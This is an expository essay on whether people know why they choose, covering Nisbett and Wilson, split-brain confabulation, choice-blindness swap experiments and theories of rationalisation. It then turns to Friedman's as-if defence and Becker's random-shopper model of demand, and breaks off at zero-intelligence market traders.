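The researchers found the best-known result by accident, after a failed attempt to study how smell affects shoppers. They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody named position as a reason. When the interviewer suggested it, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish.

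They also drew on older experiments, including one from 1931 in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold at the same time. One solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it towards the other. Most people could not find it until Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked around the room, after which they typically took less than 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which helped no one solve the problem. All of them credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

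Bibb Latané and John Darley found the same lack of awareness in more serious situations. People who overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure were less likely to help when more people had heard it, but they insisted that the presence of others had not influenced them.

Nisbett and Wilson said they chose the situations in their studies largely because they expected people to be wrong about them, so we can't use the studies to estimate how often everyday explanations are false. But the researchers often predicted wrongly too. Most of the details they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to be irrelevant had one. In one study, people read a passage from a John Updike novel that included a description of a baby's messy crib, and 86% said the description made the passage more moving. People who read the passage without it were just as moved.

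### Can an observer explain a choice as well as the person who made it?

If people explain themselves by guessing at plausible causes, outsiders with the same theories about behaviour should guess equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job application and rate the applicant. They varied five details: the applicant's looks, her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee at the interview, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not read the application, predicted how such details would affect their own ratings.

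| Rating | Correlation of readers' explanations with the real effects | Correlation of readers' explanations with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers were accurate only about intelligence, where most people share a sound theory of what ought to matter. Observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson proposed counting a correct explanation as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

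The standard is sensible, but this experiment was a weak test of it. Each correlation rests on only five details, so a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.86 and 0.90. The correlations also compare averages, which can hide differences between readers. If half the readers like the applicant more for spilling her coffee, half like her less, and each reader correctly says which, the average effect is zero. An observer who predicts no effect would then be right about the average but wrong about every reader.

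In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller objected to the statistical tests in several of these studies. They reanalysed the job application data and found clear evidence that readers had some access to their own mental processes. They also argued that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes in a way that meant participants could not detect them. An experimenter identifies a cause by comparing groups, but each reader had seen only one version of the application.

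Smith and Miller also complained that no evidence could refute the thesis. A false explanation supports it, and Nisbett and Wilson can say that a true one came from a theory that happened to fit. The comparison with observers partly answers this, because the thesis would be weakened if people regularly explained their own choices better than observers could. Agreement between people and observers is weaker evidence because, according to *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), it is a confounded test of whether people lack access to their own minds. A man who feels hungry and a friend who knows he skipped lunch will both say he ate a sandwich because he was hungry, but only the friend has to infer the hunger.

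### What did the shoppers get wrong?

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, set out four requirements for testing whether people are aware of an influence. Experimenters should ask during or soon after the decision, give people the cues they need to remember it, and avoid pressure towards a particular answer. They should also ask about whatever directly produced the decision, which Newell and Shanks think the stocking study failed to do.

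Suppose a shopper examines the stockings from left to right and switches to each new pair unless it seems worse than the one before. Since the pairs are identical, she ends up with the rightmost. Position affects her choice only by determining the order in which she looks, and she compares quality at every step. Newell and Shanks describe someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person's choice.

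If shoppers followed this rule, they were right to say they chose by quality and to deny that they chose by position. They were still wrong if they said the pair they chose was better made than the rest. Nobody asked them whether they had compared the pairs in order, so the study does not show whether they knew their own rule.

Another objection, from a commentary published with Newell and Shanks, is that the shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair, so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. Judging self-knowledge from such a case is like judging colour vision in dim light. People may report their reasons accurately when they have them and guess only when they do not. The commentary concedes that this is hard to test, because the experimenter would need to know the person's real reason.

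This objection limits how far the stocking result applies, but it leaves a problem for anyone who relies on people's explanations. The shoppers could have said they saw no difference. If people offer a reason just as readily when they have none, a listener can't tell from the answer alone whether they had one.

*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study in two ways. They expect introspection to reveal the causes of a decision, when its proper object is the process of deciding. They also confuse introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it. Both distinctions help to defend introspection, but they do less to defend everyday explanations, because someone who asks a shopper why she bought a pair of stockings usually wants to know the cause and usually asks afterwards.

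Newell and Shanks claimed there was little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they reviewed. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that the evidence is only as good as the questions experimenters ask, but thought Newell and Shanks had understated the evidence for unconscious influences.

### Mood and habit

*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* suggests that people are less often aware of habit as a cause of their actions than of planning, because planning often demands conscious attention and habit does not.

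Asaf Mazar and Wendy Wood tested whether people know why they chose as they did in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*. In an online experiment, 809 adults recalled a good, bad or neutral memory and then practised pressing keys. They were then asked to help the researchers with extra trials, and pressed one key to agree or another to refuse. Miller (2022), in *Wake up and smell the habit*, reports that people who had mostly practised the "no" key refused more often than those who had practised both keys equally. Yet they tended to explain their decisions by their mood, which had far less to do with their answers than the practice did.

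In the other study, 112 American college students said that tiredness was about twice as important as habit in making them drink coffee. The researchers then recorded the students' tiredness and coffee drinking every two hours for a week, and found that habit predicted their drinking about as well as tiredness did.

Even when they could earn money for accuracy, people gave too much credit to inner states such as mood, so they were not simply being careless. They made the same mistake about other people's behaviour, which fits Nisbett and Wilson's view that people use the same theory to explain their own behaviour and everyone else's.

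The errors in the two studies differ in size. The coffee drinkers named a real influence but misjudged its relative importance. To judge that correctly, a student would have to remember how often she drank coffee when wide awake and how often she went without it when tired. The people who refused to help may have been more like the stocking shoppers. If they pressed "no" because they had recently practised pressing that key, they had no reason for refusing that they could have reported. But a recently practised key press is very different from an everyday habit, so this experiment is weak evidence about how people explain their daily routines.

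### Comparing what people say with how they choose

Another way to test self-knowledge is to ask people how much weight they give each consideration and compare their answers with the weights that best predict their decisions. In a 1972 study of 13 professional stockbrokers choosing shares, which Newell and Shanks describe, the correlation between the two sets of weights was only 0.34.

Some of this gap may come from the way researchers ask. Newell and Shanks cite the example of a doctor who judges some patients by weight and others by blood pressure, because the two usually go together. If an experimenter invents patients whose weight and blood pressure don't go together, the doctor may keep switching between the two measures. He will rate both as very important, but each will predict his decisions only moderately well.

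People are better at recognising their own way of deciding than at describing it. Harries and colleagues asked family doctors whether they would prescribe drugs for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 charts, each showing the weights that best predicted one doctor's decisions, and picked the three that seemed closest to their own. The doctors' picks included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

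People also explain their choices more accurately when they are asked sooner. In an experiment by Lagnado and colleagues, people learned to make predictions from several clues and, after every prediction, rated how much they had relied on each clue. Their ratings closely matched the weights that the researchers calculated from their predictions.

### Homes and films

The largest recent test is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Its five studies involved 1,144 people in the United States, of whom 723 made choices and explained them and 421 acted as observers. Each chooser made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two real films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size and the quality of its kitchen.

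Earlier researchers had generally assumed that everyone scores each option in full, by multiplying the value of each attribute, a, by its weight, w, and adding up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

Morris and colleagues allowed for three shortcuts. A person can go by a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute she considers, or note only which option is better on an attribute and ignore by how much. Each of the three ways of weighting attributes (graded, equal or single) can be used with or without the third shortcut, which makes six methods.

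Suppose a woman gives size a weight of 0.5, the kitchen 0.3 and quiet 0.1. On a scale from 0 to 1, home A scores 0.6 for size, 0.3 for its kitchen and 0.2 for quiet. Home B scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Method | Home A | Home B | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scoring | 0.41 | 0.49 | B |
| Size only | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| Equal weights | 1.1 | 1.9 | B |
| Her own weights, counting only which home is better | 0.5 | 0.4 | A |

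A person's 100 choices between different homes can show which method she most likely used, though a single choice cannot. Morris and colleagues estimated each person's method and weights this way. Only 40% of people used full scoring, so the older studies had probably compared many people's accounts with the wrong model.

After choosing, people reported how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of the shortcuts and said whether they had used them.

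| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between stated and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Someone guessing at random would describe the whole method correctly one time in six. Most people got at least part of it wrong, and individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. People who considered themselves introspective were no more accurate than the rest.

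Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists predicted the average correlation for the homes. Their mean prediction was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. Senior academics were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The experts were much better at predicting how many people would describe their whole method correctly, guessing 36% on average.

### Did the choosers know more than observers?

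Choosers might have worked out their weights by remembering what they picked. To test this, Morris and colleagues paired each observer with a chooser, showed the observer all of that person's choices, and paid the observer for accuracy. This was a harder comparison than the job application one, where observers had seen only a short description of the details that varied.

The choosers still did better, although nobody paid them to be accurate. For homes, the average correlation was 0.80 for choosers and about 0.63 for observers. For films, it was 0.57 for choosers and about 0.32 for observers. Choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely to identify the whole method.

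This is good evidence against the claim that people explain their own choices no better than an observer could, but weaker evidence that they were directly aware of how they chose. A chooser might already know that she hates small homes and infer that size must have mattered. If so, people with more experience of choosing homes or films should have been more accurate, but they were not. Observers were also no more accurate about choosers of a similar age and background than about others, as they might have been if people were relying on theories typical of their group. Morris and colleagues think direct awareness is the most plausible explanation but accept that others are possible.

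The experiment also made self-knowledge easier than it often is. Every attribute appeared by name in the table, and people had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, so they only had to remember which one. Excluding these people shows that this explains little of the accuracy, but the other advantages remain.

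Participants also picked from descriptions of possible methods, whereas in everyday life people have to find their own words. Morris and colleagues first asked for a free description but did not analyse the answers. They did not try to influence choices without people's knowledge, as Nisbett and Wilson had done with the word pairs, or secretly swap a choice afterwards, as studies of choice blindness do.

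### Which causes can people report?

The people choosing homes were reporting on attributes they had read and compared. Maier's hint and the word pairs were also in plain view, but people had no reason to think of them as causes when they answered. People therefore seem better at reporting what they considered than what led them to consider it. In an example from Newell and Shanks, a woman orders spinach because she believes it is healthy, a belief that came from her mother's advice. She can give her real reason without knowing where it came from, like the customer who bought rum after seeing an advertisement.

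Nisbett and Wilson could accept much of this. They granted that people know what they are paying attention to and what they intend, often better than an observer does. A woman who decides after ten homes to choose by size alone knows that she made that decision, while an observer has to infer it. Nisbett and Wilson would say she knows the contents of her mind, not its processes. But if she keeps to the decision, her report of it also accurately describes how she chose.

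They also predicted that people will be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and when few other plausible causes compete with it. The attributes of a home are noticeable and plausible causes, but nine of them compete. Choosers were better at identifying which attributes mattered to them than observers who had seen the same choices. A shared theory of what people want in a home can't easily explain that difference. Position on a table isn't a plausible cause. Habit is plausible enough once someone suggests it, but tiredness is easier to notice.

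Morris and colleagues propose an experiment that would test both kinds of knowledge in the same person. Other researchers have found that subtle visual cues can change how people weigh attributes. Suppose an experimenter faintly highlights the kitchen row in the table, and the weight a woman gives to kitchens rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If she reports 0.4 but denies that the highlighting affected her, she knows how she chose but not what changed her priorities. If she reports 0.2, she is probably describing what she usually wants in a home rather than the choices she has just made.

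## Why do people defend choices they did not make?

When people explained their preferences among homes, Morris and colleagues had to estimate people's true reasons from 100 choices. In some other experiments, researchers know an explanation is wrong because people are explaining something they lacked the information to do or a choice they never made.

### The chicken and the snow

In most people, the left half of the brain controls speech and the right hand, and the right half controls the left hand. A thick band of nerve fibres called the corpus callosum connects the two halves. Surgeons have occasionally cut it to treat severe epilepsy. After the operation, a picture flashed on one side of a patient's view reaches only the opposite half of the brain.

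The American neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga used this to separate what a patient did from what he could explain. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes his best-known experiment. The left half of a patient's brain received a picture of a chicken claw, and the right half a snow scene. The patient then pointed to cards that went with what he had seen. With his right hand he chose a chicken to match the claw, and with his left a shovel to match the snow. When the experimenter asked why, the patient replied that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The shovel was a correct choice, but the half of his brain that controlled speech had no information about the snow, and his explanation for choosing the shovel was false.

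In *A little history goes a long way*, LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020) describe another patient from the same research, who stood up when the words "stand up" reached only the right half of his brain, and said that he needed to stretch. They link such answers to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when events don't match what they expect. The patient notices his body doing something he did not decide to do, and finding a reason relieves the discomfort. Gazzaniga called the capacity that produces these reasons the "interpreter". He applied the idea to everyone in an interview for BrainFacts' *Splitting the Human Brain In Two*, saying "We're constantly explaining ourselves to ourselves."

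That is a lot to conclude from split-brain patients. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Split-Brain* that researchers have studied only a few, and that these patients differ in how much surgeons cut and in what they can do. Patients can usually tell that something has appeared anywhere in their view, and say where, even when they can't name it. A patient who said he saw "nothing" may have meant that he could not identify it. If some information still crosses between the halves of the brain, some of the patients' explanations may be guesses from partial knowledge.

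The basic finding also holds in more recent patients. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of three people whose corpus callosum surgeons had cut completely. One of them, TJ, located a touch on the same hand 26 times out of 26, but pointed to the matching spot on the other hand only 4 times out of 30. When she struggled to copy a pattern of blocks with her right hand, she said something was wrong with her vision. She then copied five of six patterns correctly with her left hand. But she had attempted only two with her right, and another of the three patients copied every pattern with either hand. A fourth patient, who still had about a centimetre of the connection, showed no sign of a divided brain.

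These patients show that a person can give a fluent but false reason without realising that they don't know the real one. Researchers can't infer from them how often healthy people do this, because the two halves of a healthy brain share information. To study healthy people, researchers had to find another way to separate what people did from what they knew about it.

### Swapped faces, jam and opinions

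In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues did this with a card trick. The experimenter held up photographs of two women and asked the participant to point to the more attractive one. He laid both photographs face down, slid one across the table, and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other woman's photograph behind each picture, so the participant received the face they had rejected.

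The 120 participants reported only 13% of the swaps at the time. After most of the others, they explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down. One said that he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen was not wearing any. The researchers called this choice blindness. They found that these explanations differed little from those for genuine choices in emotion, detail or certainty.

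That similarity could mean that people invent reasons for their genuine choices too, or that a quick choice between two unfamiliar faces leaves little to remember. Like the shoppers comparing identical stockings, participants may have had no clear reason to report in either case.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues repeated the trick with tastes and opinions. For the jam study, they built jars with a lid at each end and a different jam in each half, then turned them over between tastings. For the moral survey, they changed the wording of a statement but left the person's rating in place. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor emails now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted to.

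| Study | What the researchers switched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, 180 shoppers | The jam or tea they had preferred | People noticed no more than a third of the switches |
| 2012, 160 people | Two answers in a moral survey | 69% missed at least one of the two changes |
| 2013, 162 Swedish voters | Answers on issues that divided left and right | People noticed 22% of the changes |

The 69% figure is less dramatic than it looks. If people had a 50% chance of noticing each of the two changes, independently of the other, 75% would miss at least one. In the election study, after defending some of the altered answers, up to 48% of the voters were willing to consider switching between the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, while polls at the time estimated that about 10% of voters were persuadable. But saying on a questionnaire that you would consider switching is a much weaker commitment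 than voting for the other side.

### Noticing without saying so

Johansson's participants might have noticed the swap and said nothing, as a diner who gets the wrong dish may eat it without complaint. Grassi and colleagues tested this possibility with a computer version of the task in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). In one experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and in another, 23 people chose between black-and-white faces. The computer showed each person the wrong picture in eight of 30 rounds. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked people to pick out the swapped pairs.

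| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps people reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Swaps people identified afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Unreported swaps people identified afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Ordinary rounds people mistook for swaps | 3% | 9% |

In an experiment with photographs, people who had said nothing at the time could still identify most of the swaps afterwards. Only 10 of the 41 participants reported the first swap when it happened, but 31 identified it later. Ten participants never reported any swap, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others had assumed they had pressed the wrong key.

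The figure for faces is much lower, at 29%, but people also forget faces easily. They later identified only 53% of the face swaps they had reported aloud. If they had noticed all the unreported swaps and remembered them equally well, they should have identified about 53% of those too. If they had noticed none and were guessing, they should have identified about 9%. The actual figure is almost halfway between, so they may have noticed about half. The same calculation for photographs suggests that they noticed nearly all the unreported swaps.

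Hindsight could inflate these estimates. Someone who sees both photographs again may realise only then that the one she explained was not the one she preferred. Grassi and colleagues therefore also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened more after swaps than in ordinary rounds, including after swaps that people did not report at the time.

A wider pupil can also reflect mental effort, and it doesn't prove the person was aware of the swap. An earlier study of choice blindness found the same widening and attributed it to effort. The best test would be the swaps that people neither reported nor identified later. In the photograph experiment, only 16 such cases, from 11 people, had usable pupil data, and these cases showed no clear widening. In the face experiment, pupils widened even in such cases, so people may have noticed the swaps and forgotten them, or reacted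 without being aware of them.

Eight of the ten people who never reported a photograph swap said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. If they knew it was the wrong picture, they were playing along rather than confabulating. Others seem to have changed their minds. One participant said the two pictures looked similar but this one seemed more vivid. Such a reason can accurately describe her current preference, although it does not explain her original choice.

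These results weaken the case for choice blindness on computers more than they weaken the original study. A participant at a computer can explain a mismatch by assuming she pressed the wrong key, but someone who has just picked up a photograph from the table cannot. She may doubt her memory instead, or notice the trick and be too polite to accuse the experimenter. Grassi and colleagues expect that in both settings some participants notice the switch without reporting it, but they tested only the computer version, with small groups of people.

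### Accepting a swap when told to look for one

Politeness is a less likely reason for silence if the experimenter has asked people to report swaps. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* describes an online experiment in which people received this instruction and still accepted as their own choices some options they had rejected. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, concludes from this research that choice blindness does not depend on deception. So the 13% figure probably overstates how often people fail to notice swaps, but they do sometimes fail.

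Trust in the experimenter also matters. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which people received cues about the experimenter's competence. People reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. They may have doubted the photograph more or felt freer to point out a mistake.

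The online experiment led its researchers to sketch an explanation based on probability. People accept a swap when their trust in what they are shown outweighs the signs that it is wrong. Suppose a woman remembers choosing the other face. Either the experimenter swapped the photographs and her memory is right, or he did not and her memory is wrong. If s is how likely she thinks a swap is, and m is how likely her memory is to be right, then the chance of a swap is

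s × m / [s × m + (1 − s) × (1 − m)]

| How likely she thinks a swap is | How reliable her memory is | Chance that this photograph was swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1% |
| 1 in 20 | 90% | 32% |
| 1 in 4 | 90% | 75% |
| 1 in 4 | 60% | 33% |

In the first row, she should trust the photograph over her memory. She might move to the second row if the experimenter is incompetent, or to the third if she has been warned about swaps. But if the faces are so alike that her memory is poor, she should accept the photograph even if she expects swaps. This fits Grassi and colleagues' finding that people reported fewer swaps when they were less confident in their choice, or when the two faces were similarly attractive. They also cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of the swaps.

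Accepting a swap can therefore be a reasonable mistake about what happened, but the explanations people then give are harder to justify. A careful participant would say that she must have liked the earrings, but people often just say that they liked them.

To investigate where these reasons come from, Vogel scanned people's brains while they explained choices they had not made. They used the same network of brain regions that people use to work out what others are thinking. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain their own behaviour much as they would explain a stranger's. But each of these regions has several functions, so the overlap does not show that people were treating themselves as strangers.

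### What is rationalisation for?

Cushman argues that people benefit from inventing reasons for their actions because much of their behaviour comes from instinct, habit and social norms, which can guide them well without their knowing why. A person who works out which beliefs and desires would have made an act sensible can then use that guidance when planning.

Suppose a woman avoids a street at night because it makes her uneasy. When someone asks why, she says the street is dangerous. She had no such belief when she turned away, but her unease may have been a response to real signs of danger. Now that she has the belief, she can use it when she decides where to live. Cushman calls rationalisations like hers useful fictions.

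Invented reasons are only as useful as the behaviour they explain. Someone who follows Hesiod's rule against fouling springs, and concludes that fouled water is harmful, has learned something true. A doctor who has always prescribed valerian for hysteria would be wrong to conclude that it must calm spasms. A person can learn nothing about her own taste from a swapped photograph, so on Cushman's account choice blindness is a useful process going wrong. If the process works as he describes, people should abandon an invented reason once they learn that the act it explained had an arbitrary cause.

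Several replies published with Cushman's article in 2020 disagreed about the benefit of rationalisation. Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka argued that it sometimes helps people by making their beliefs less accurate, and that its main advantage is making people more predictable and so more attractive as partners. Jake Quilty-Dunn argued that the rationalisations people use to reduce dissonance protect their image of themselves as competent and moral. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer questioned whether rationalisation is common enough to need this kind of explanation, since people often act on reasons they really have.

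In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people produce reasons mainly to justify themselves to others and to persuade them. On their view, most people's one-sided reasoning serves this purpose well, just as a lawyer's one-sided argument serves a client. They predict that people will judge their own arguments less strictly than other people's, and will reason better in groups, where others can challenge them.

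Mercier tested the first prediction with Emmanuel Trouche, Johansson and Hall in 2016, using a version of the swap. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave their arguments. They then judged what they thought were other people's arguments, one of which was really their own. More than half of those who did not recognise their own argument rejected it. They were more likely to reject it when their original answer had been wrong, so they were not simply dismissing whatever a stranger said. However, people who fail to recognise their own argument may never have found it very convincing.

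The prediction about groups has support too. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle that 9% of those working alone solved, compared with 75% of groups after discussion. With five or six students in each group, the chance that at least one could have solved it alone was only about 40%, so discussion seems to have helped some groups find an answer that no member would have found alone.

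The psychologist Jonathan Evans objected that people use the same general abilities for reasoning and for making decisions, so explicit thinking cannot be only for argument. People also justify themselves when they are alone. Mercier and Sperber can answer that they are preparing for criticism, but this answer makes their theory harder to test, because almost any private thought could be preparation for an argument.

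Yong, Li and Kanazawa argue in *Not So Much Rational but Rationalizing* that people choose the explanation that best fits what they already believe, the kind of person they want to be and how they want others to see them. Seeming inconsistent may sometimes hurt a person more than being wrong. A man who prides himself on generosity but walks past a beggar may decide that giving money would only do harm. Whether or not it is true, this belief protects his opinion of himself and his standing with his friends. If this account is right, people will distort their reasons most when an honest answer would embarrass them.

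Yong and colleagues also propose that only humans rationalise, but they admit this is speculative because animals cannot say why they did something. Another problem they acknowledge is that much of their evidence consists of cases where humans do rationalise. Such cases can show that rationalising is common and sometimes useful, but not that it evolved because it was useful.

These theories are compatible, since one capacity can have several uses, but they make different predictions about when people will rationalise. An experimenter could test this by telling some participants that nobody will read their explanations. If people invent reasons mainly to persuade others or protect their standing, they should do it less in private. If they do it mainly to learn from their own behaviour, privacy should make little difference, but it should matter whether the behaviour contained anything worth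 learning.

### When an invented reason comes true

An invented reason can affect what a person does next. In 2014 Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between the same pairs of faces again after a swap. The swap made people more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected, and they rated it higher. Grassi and colleagues note that not every study has found such changes, and suggest that people may have changed their minds knowingly or forgotten their first choice.

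Thomas Strandberg and colleagues found stronger evidence in 2018 with political opinions. They secretly reversed some of people's survey answers, then asked one group only to confirm the answers and another to explain them as well. People corrected about half of the altered answers. Both groups' opinions moved towards the altered answers, and the shift was still there a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments.

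Forgetting can't easily explain the difference between the groups, because both had seen altered answers. Giving arguments seems to have added to the effect. But the researchers measured opinions on a survey, and people's answers on an issue they care little about may change easily without affecting how they vote.

Suppose a man opposes a higher petrol tax, and an experimenter secretly changes his answer to show support. He defends the changed answer by saying that the tax would clean up the city's air. If he remembers that argument a month later and votes for the tax because of it, the reason he invented has become a real reason for his vote.

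He may then support cycle lanes and oppose a new motorway. An observer who saw only these later decisions would correctly infer a stable concern for clean air and could predict his next vote, but would be wrong to assume that he had always had this concern.

### Is there anything underneath?

The behavioural scientist Nick Chater, who worked on the 2014 face study, takes this idea much further. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he argues that people have no store of hidden beliefs and preferences to report, and instead improvise their thoughts from moment to moment, drawing on memories of earlier thoughts and actions. On this view, participants improvise their reasons both for the face they chose and for the one swapped in, which would explain why the two kinds of explanation sounded so similar.

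An obvious objection is that if people made up their preferences each time, it would be hard to explain why their choices are so stable. Agranov and Ortoleva's students usually gave the same answer each time they saw a question, and the people choosing between homes showed consistent priorities.

Chater argues that people improvise from precedent. A woman who chose the quieter home last time remembers doing so and chooses a quiet one again, much as a judge follows earlier rulings. The man who came to care about clean air shows how such a precedent could begin by accident. Consistent choices alone therefore cannot show whether people act on stored preferences or remembered precedents, since either would produce them.

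Precedent is a less convincing explanation when a person can't remember the earlier choice. In 2001 Matthew Lieberman and colleagues asked patients with severe amnesia to rank art prints and then choose between pairs of them. Afterwards the patients liked the prints they had chosen more than before and the ones they had rejected less, as healthy people did, although they could barely remember which prints they had chosen between. Chater could call what lasted an unconscious trace of past thinking, but if the trace reliably affects what a person chooses, it is hard to distinguish from a hidden preference.

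Part of the disagreement is about what a preference is. If a preference has to be a fully formed opinion that a person can find by introspection, the swap experiments make it doubtful that people have one about every face or jam. Economists need only a reliable ranking of options, which a utility function can describe whether the ranking comes from a stored taste, a habit or a precedent. Chater's view is a problem for these models only where the ranking changes, as it did for some people after they defended a choice they had not made.

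## When does a maximising model still predict well?

If a maximising model needs only a reliable ranking of options, an economist may not care what produces the ranking. The American economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of this attitude in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". He argued that a theory should be judged by whether it predicts accurately enough for its purpose, and that showing its assumptions are unrealistic proves very little because every useful theory leaves things out.

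### Friedman's as-if defence

Friedman imagined predicting where leaves grow on a tree by assuming that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as possible, knows the relevant physics and can move at once to any free position. Leaves do none of this, but the model correctly predicts that more of them grow on the sunny side. An expert billiard player likewise shoots as if he had solved the equations for the paths of the balls, because otherwise he would not be an expert.

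Friedman applied the same reasoning to firms. A firm may set its prices by habit or even by chance, but it prospers if the result is close to what a profit maximiser would have done and otherwise loses money. The firms that survive will therefore tend to behave as if they maximised profits. Friedman gave even more weight to economists' long record of using the assumption without seeing its predictions fail, though he admitted it was hard to document.

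The main objection is that a model that is right for the wrong reasons can fail when conditions change. If someone builds a high wall on the sunny side of the tree in July, Friedman's model predicts that the leaves will move to the light at once. A botanist who knows that sunlight makes leaves grow will expect the change to take much longer. Friedman preferred the botanist's explanation because it belongs to a more general theory.

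Friedman also answered the objection, using the formula for falling bodies, which ignores air and works for a ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather. He thought a good hypothesis should include a statement of where it works, and that people learn this from its successes and failures. But someone who understands air resistance can predict roughly how the first parachute will fall, while experience with balls and feathers is little help. The philosopher Daniel Hausman compared Friedman's test to buying a used car after a test drive without looking under the bonnet. The drive shows how the car runs today, but the buyer wants to know how it will run on other roads.

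### Becker's random shoppers

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that the law of demand, a central prediction of maximising models, does not require anyone to maximise. Under this law, people buy less of something when its price rises.

Suppose many shoppers each have $100 to divide between rice and other goods, and each picks a division at random, with every division equally likely. On average they spend half their money on rice, which buys 50 kilos at $1 a kilo and 25 kilos at $2. About a quarter of them will, by chance, buy more rice at the higher price than at the lower one. But with 10,000 shoppers, the average will almost always be within a kilo of 50 at the lower price and within a kilo of 25 at the higher price.

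The average share doesn't have to be half. In a version with two goods, Peck (2006) lets the random shares follow any distribution. If shoppers spend a share α of their income on rice on average, then

average quantity = α × income / price

With α at 0.3, they buy 30 kilos at $1 and 15 at $2. This holds as long as the price change does not alter how they divide their money.

Becker also considered shoppers who keep buying the same basket whenever they can afford it. Suppose rice and other goods both cost $1 a unit, then rice doubles in price and everyone's income rises from $100 to $150. A woman who used to buy 80 kilos of rice and 20 units of other goods would now need $180 for the same basket. She has to buy less rice, because even if she bought nothing else she could afford only 75 kilos. A man who used to buy 20 kilos of rice and 80 units of other goods needs only $120, so he can keep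 buying the same basket. Total sales of rice fall even though neither shopper has reconsidered what they want.

In both cases the budget does the work, as *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) points out. A fall in sales after a price rise is therefore weak evidence that individual shoppers are rational. The random shoppers' average purchases even match those of one person who maximises

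u = rice × other goods

since she would always spend half her money on each. An economist who saw only the totals could fit this function to them and correctly predict that average sales at $3 will be 16.7 kilos. He would be wrong about how every one of the shoppers decides.

He would also be wrong to conclude that the shoppers were getting the most out of their money, since most had picked a basket they liked less than another they could have afforded. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, conclude that economists who drop the assumption of rationality can still claim that markets are orderly, but not that they are optimal. Becker meant to defend standard economics by showing that its predictions hold even when people behave irrationally. Moscati and Tubaro, in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, compare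 rational choice with his random model and judge the as-if defence weak.

Becker's argument does not show that people choose at random. If shoppers were equally likely to divide their budgets in any way, as he assumed, they would spend the same total on rice at every price, whereas real drivers spend more on petrol when its price rises. Consistency tests can also distinguish individual maximisers from random shoppers. The economist Israel Kirzner objected in 1962 that Becker took prices as given. Kirzner thought prices reach the right level only because people notice that their plans have failed and make better ones.

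### Markets of random traders

In Vernon Smith's 1962 experiments, small groups of people traded an item by calling out offers. Smith gave each buyer a private value for the item and each seller a private cost. Over several trading days, prices usually approached the equilibrium, at which buyers want exactly as many items as sellers offer.

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that made random offers. Some could offer any price. Others could not trade at a loss, so buyers never bid above their value and sellers never asked for less than their cost.

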